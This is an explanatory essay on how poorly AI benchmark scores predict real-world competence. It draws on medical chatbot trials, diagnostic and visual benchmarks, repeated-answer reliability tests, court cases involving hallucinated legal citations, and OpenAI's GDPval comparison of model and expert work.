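The first loss of information happened because people didn't tell the models enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, participants left important details out of their first message. In seven of those, the participant later mentioned more symptoms, which a good doctor would have asked about.

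The second loss was larger. The model named a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, but only about half as many participants included one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Nothing marked the correct suggestions out from the wrong ones, and 38.7% of the conditions that participants listed at the end were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

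The models themselves caused some of the failures. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave part of an American phone number and recommended the Australian emergency line.

The last column of the table shows that even with complete information, the models chose the wrong course of action more than 40% of the time, an error that had nothing to do with the participants. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions but the worst at choosing what to do about them. Naming a condition depends heavily on recall, while deciding between a doctor's appointment and an ambulance is closer to judgement.

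The researchers also tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions and found that their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. When another language model played the patient in place of the participants, it identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did, and its results for each scenario did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

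The experiment took place in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. A newer model might ask better questions and make its main recommendation clearer, but higher exam scores alone wouldn't be good evidence of that, because the older models already had the knowledge. The participants also weren't ill. People with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or they might be too frightened to describe it carefully.

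*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) suggests that the design of the conversation matters. Google offered 5,960 American adults help preparing for a doctor's appointment, either from a chatbot with minimal instructions or from one of two agents that followed a set structure. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's, better suited to each patient's circumstances, and similarly safe. More of the agents' users felt prepared and confident about what to ask. This is some evidence that structure can reduce the first kind of loss, though people can feel prepared without having received the right advice.

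Users with some medical training can benefit much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students probably knew which details to mention and could recognise a good suggestion. The model's knowledge was therefore valuable, but users needed some competence to draw on it.

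### Asking questions and revising a diagnosis

A doctor seldom starts with a complete written case, and tests that withhold some information produce lower scores. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models and resident physicians each had up to 20 exchanges with a simulated patient to diagnose 60 difficult cases. The residents got 48% right, using 40% fewer exchanges than the models, which averaged 27%. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were old by then, so the gap has probably narrowed.

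*KlinikeBench* (2026) tested much newer models and checked how they reached a diagnosis as well as whether it was right. To pass a case, a model also had to ask the essential questions and use the tools the case required.

| Model | Right diagnosis | Essential questions asked | Required tools used | Whole assessment passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 89.9% | 44.1% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 85.5% | 27.9% | 16.8% |
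| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.4% | 85.1% | 24.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 66.4% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.4% | 87.8% | 13.8% | 8.1% |

A model's diagnosis score is a poor guide to whether it would carry out a careful assessment. The three Claude models scored within about three points of each other on diagnosis, but Opus 5 passed more than twice as many assessments as Sonnet 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro made the right diagnosis less than half as often as GPT-4o but passed twice as many cases. GPT-5.3-Codex diagnosed 84.4% of the cases correctly and passed 3.6%.

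A pass mark this strict can make models look worse than they are. Doctors also skip steps on a checklist, sometimes for good reason, so the 29.4% doesn't mean that a doctor would have passed where Opus 5 failed. But skipping the examination can be dangerous even when the first guess is right, because the doctor may miss a second problem.

Medical schools have a more direct test of judgement, the script concordance test. Suppose a patient on simvastatin has aching muscles, and the doctor suspects that the drug is damaging them. A blood test then shows a normal level of creatine kinase, an enzyme that damaged muscles release. The test-taker rates how this result changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Answering requires remembering what the enzyme indicates and judging how much weight the result deserves.

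Experienced clinicians often disagree about such questions, so the scoring allows for more than one good answer. An answer's score is usually the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If six of ten clinicians choose −1, three choose −2 and one chooses 0, then −1 earns a full point, −2 earns half a point and 0 earns a sixth.

*Medmarks* (2026) describes a public collection of 750 of these questions, which McCoy and colleagues assembled in 2025 from ten international datasets in fields such as surgery, psychiatry and paediatrics. According to *ER-Reason* (2025), the four leading models the researchers tested consistently did worse than expert clinicians. That contrasts with the near-perfect scores on licensing exams.

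The comparison somewhat favours the clinicians, because the panel's answers define what is correct and other clinicians with the same training tend to share the panel's habits, including any bad ones. A model that weighed the blood test more accurately than the panel would lose points. The results show that those models revised their beliefs differently from experts, which is worrying but doesn't prove that they revised them less well. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

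### Questions that nearly everyone can answer

In a person, knowledge of advanced material is good evidence of competence at elementary tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is also true of models by asking them 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

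The Google researchers started from failures that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if failing it would look absurd for a system that can do advanced mathematics. They grouped each question with three close variants, which made 136 families of four.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five models' average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a family of questions correctly on repeated tries. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on this stricter measure, 92.4%. The weakest model's score for solving a family at least once was 80 points higher than its score for solving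 it consistently.

Small error rates add up in any long task. If each step has a 97% chance of success and errors are independent, the chance of completing four steps without a mistake is 0.97<sup>4</sup>, or 89%. For 20 steps, it is 54%. Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how often it fails at things it can do. A user who has seen a model succeed once may reasonably expect it to succeed again, since a person who can do something simple once, such as read a neon sign, can usually do it again.

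The researchers chose the questions because they caused errors, so the models surely do better on easy questions in general. People also make careless mistakes when they repeat a simple task many times, so 85.8% shouldn't be compared with a perfect human score.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra thinking helped much less with perception than with text. Other tests point to the same weakness. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on tasks that require repeated looking, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, despite Fable's strong results in reasoning and coding. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analysed 8,573 failed attempts at questions about images and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something not directly visible, and just 5% to abstract reasoning.

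However, models can score higher than people on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relative positions, such as which object is closer to another, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions that required estimating distances, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. These gaps are approximate because the people and the models answered different selections of questions.

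Within vision, too, a high score on one ability doesn't show that a model will do well on others. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested 21 visual abilities, and GPT-6 Astra ranked first or joint first in 14 of them. But it trailed a Qwen model in perceiving colour, and no model scored above 45.3% at reading text content. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) gave 39 models a set of tests from human psychology. The models were generally strong on the memory tests and weak on those that involve picturing objects in space, which people can do without special knowledge.

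### The citations that nobody looked up

Lawyers have run into trouble by assuming that a model that seemed knowledgeable had done legal research. In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca, two New York lawyers represented a client suing an airline over a personal injury. Their research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT, and they filed a brief citing at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

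In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge punished them less for the original mistake than for failing to check it and then refusing to correct it. They had tried to verify the model's output by asking the same model for more output.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of cases in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455. Vaquill, a company that sells legal software, counted 2,184 cases in the 10 October update, 1,492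 of them in the United States. The total had grown by about five cases a day since May.

These numbers don't show that models invent more citations than they used to, because more people are using AI in court, and judges and opponents now know what to look for. The database also can't show what share of filings contain invented cases, because nobody counts the filings without them.

Some people represent themselves in court and may have no access to a legal database or training in how to use one. A man who appealed without a lawyer in Western Australia in 2023 cited authorities that the court found to be fictitious. He could hardly have been expected to know that a citation might look real and be fictitious.

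Lawyers have less excuse for trusting a model's citations, since they can look up a case in minutes. But they are used to trusting detailed citations from other lawyers. A colleague who gives a case's name, court, year and a quotation has almost certainly read the case or copied the details from someone who had, because people rarely get such details any other way. A model can generate all of these details for a case that doesn't exist, so a detailed citation from a model isn't reliable evidence that the case is real.

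Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that such filings persist despite court orders, professional guidance and training courses. Lawyers still need to check the output of specialised tools that search legal documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which these tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. An invented citation doesn't always mean the legal argument is wrong, and Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* reports that some lawyers have still won because they were right on the merits.

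### Whole tasks from professional work

A more direct way to find out whether a model can do an expert's work is to give both the same job and compare the results. OpenAI did this in *GDPval* (2025) for 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. Workers in these occupations earn a combined $3 trillion a year. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and a few take several weeks. The main measure is how often a model's work is judged better than an expert's.

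The results are much better than one might expect from the medical conversations or the court filings. In September 2025, Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of blind comparisons on 220 tasks, with GPT-5 close behind. In OpenAI's updated results, several models were above 50% and the best reached roughly 74%.

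Memory helps with these tasks, but a model can't complete one just by recalling facts. It has to decide what matters in the brief, organise the material and produce something a specialist would accept. The high scores are therefore good evidence of competence in this kind of work, and much better evidence than a quiz score. The models also finished about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than the experts, although Axios points out that this comparison leaves out the cost of human oversight.

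The tasks are easier than many real jobs in one way, because someone has already written down what is needed. The models in the study by Bean and colleagues also did well when they received the whole scenario at once. As The Decoder notes, *GDPval* gives a model only one attempt at each task, so it doesn't test whether the model can ask a client for a missing document, respond to criticism of a draft or adapt when the client's needs change. An average win rate also doesn't show how serious the failures are. A report with a clumsy layout and a report with an invented court case could both count as one loss, even though the invented case is a more serious error that could end up before a judge.
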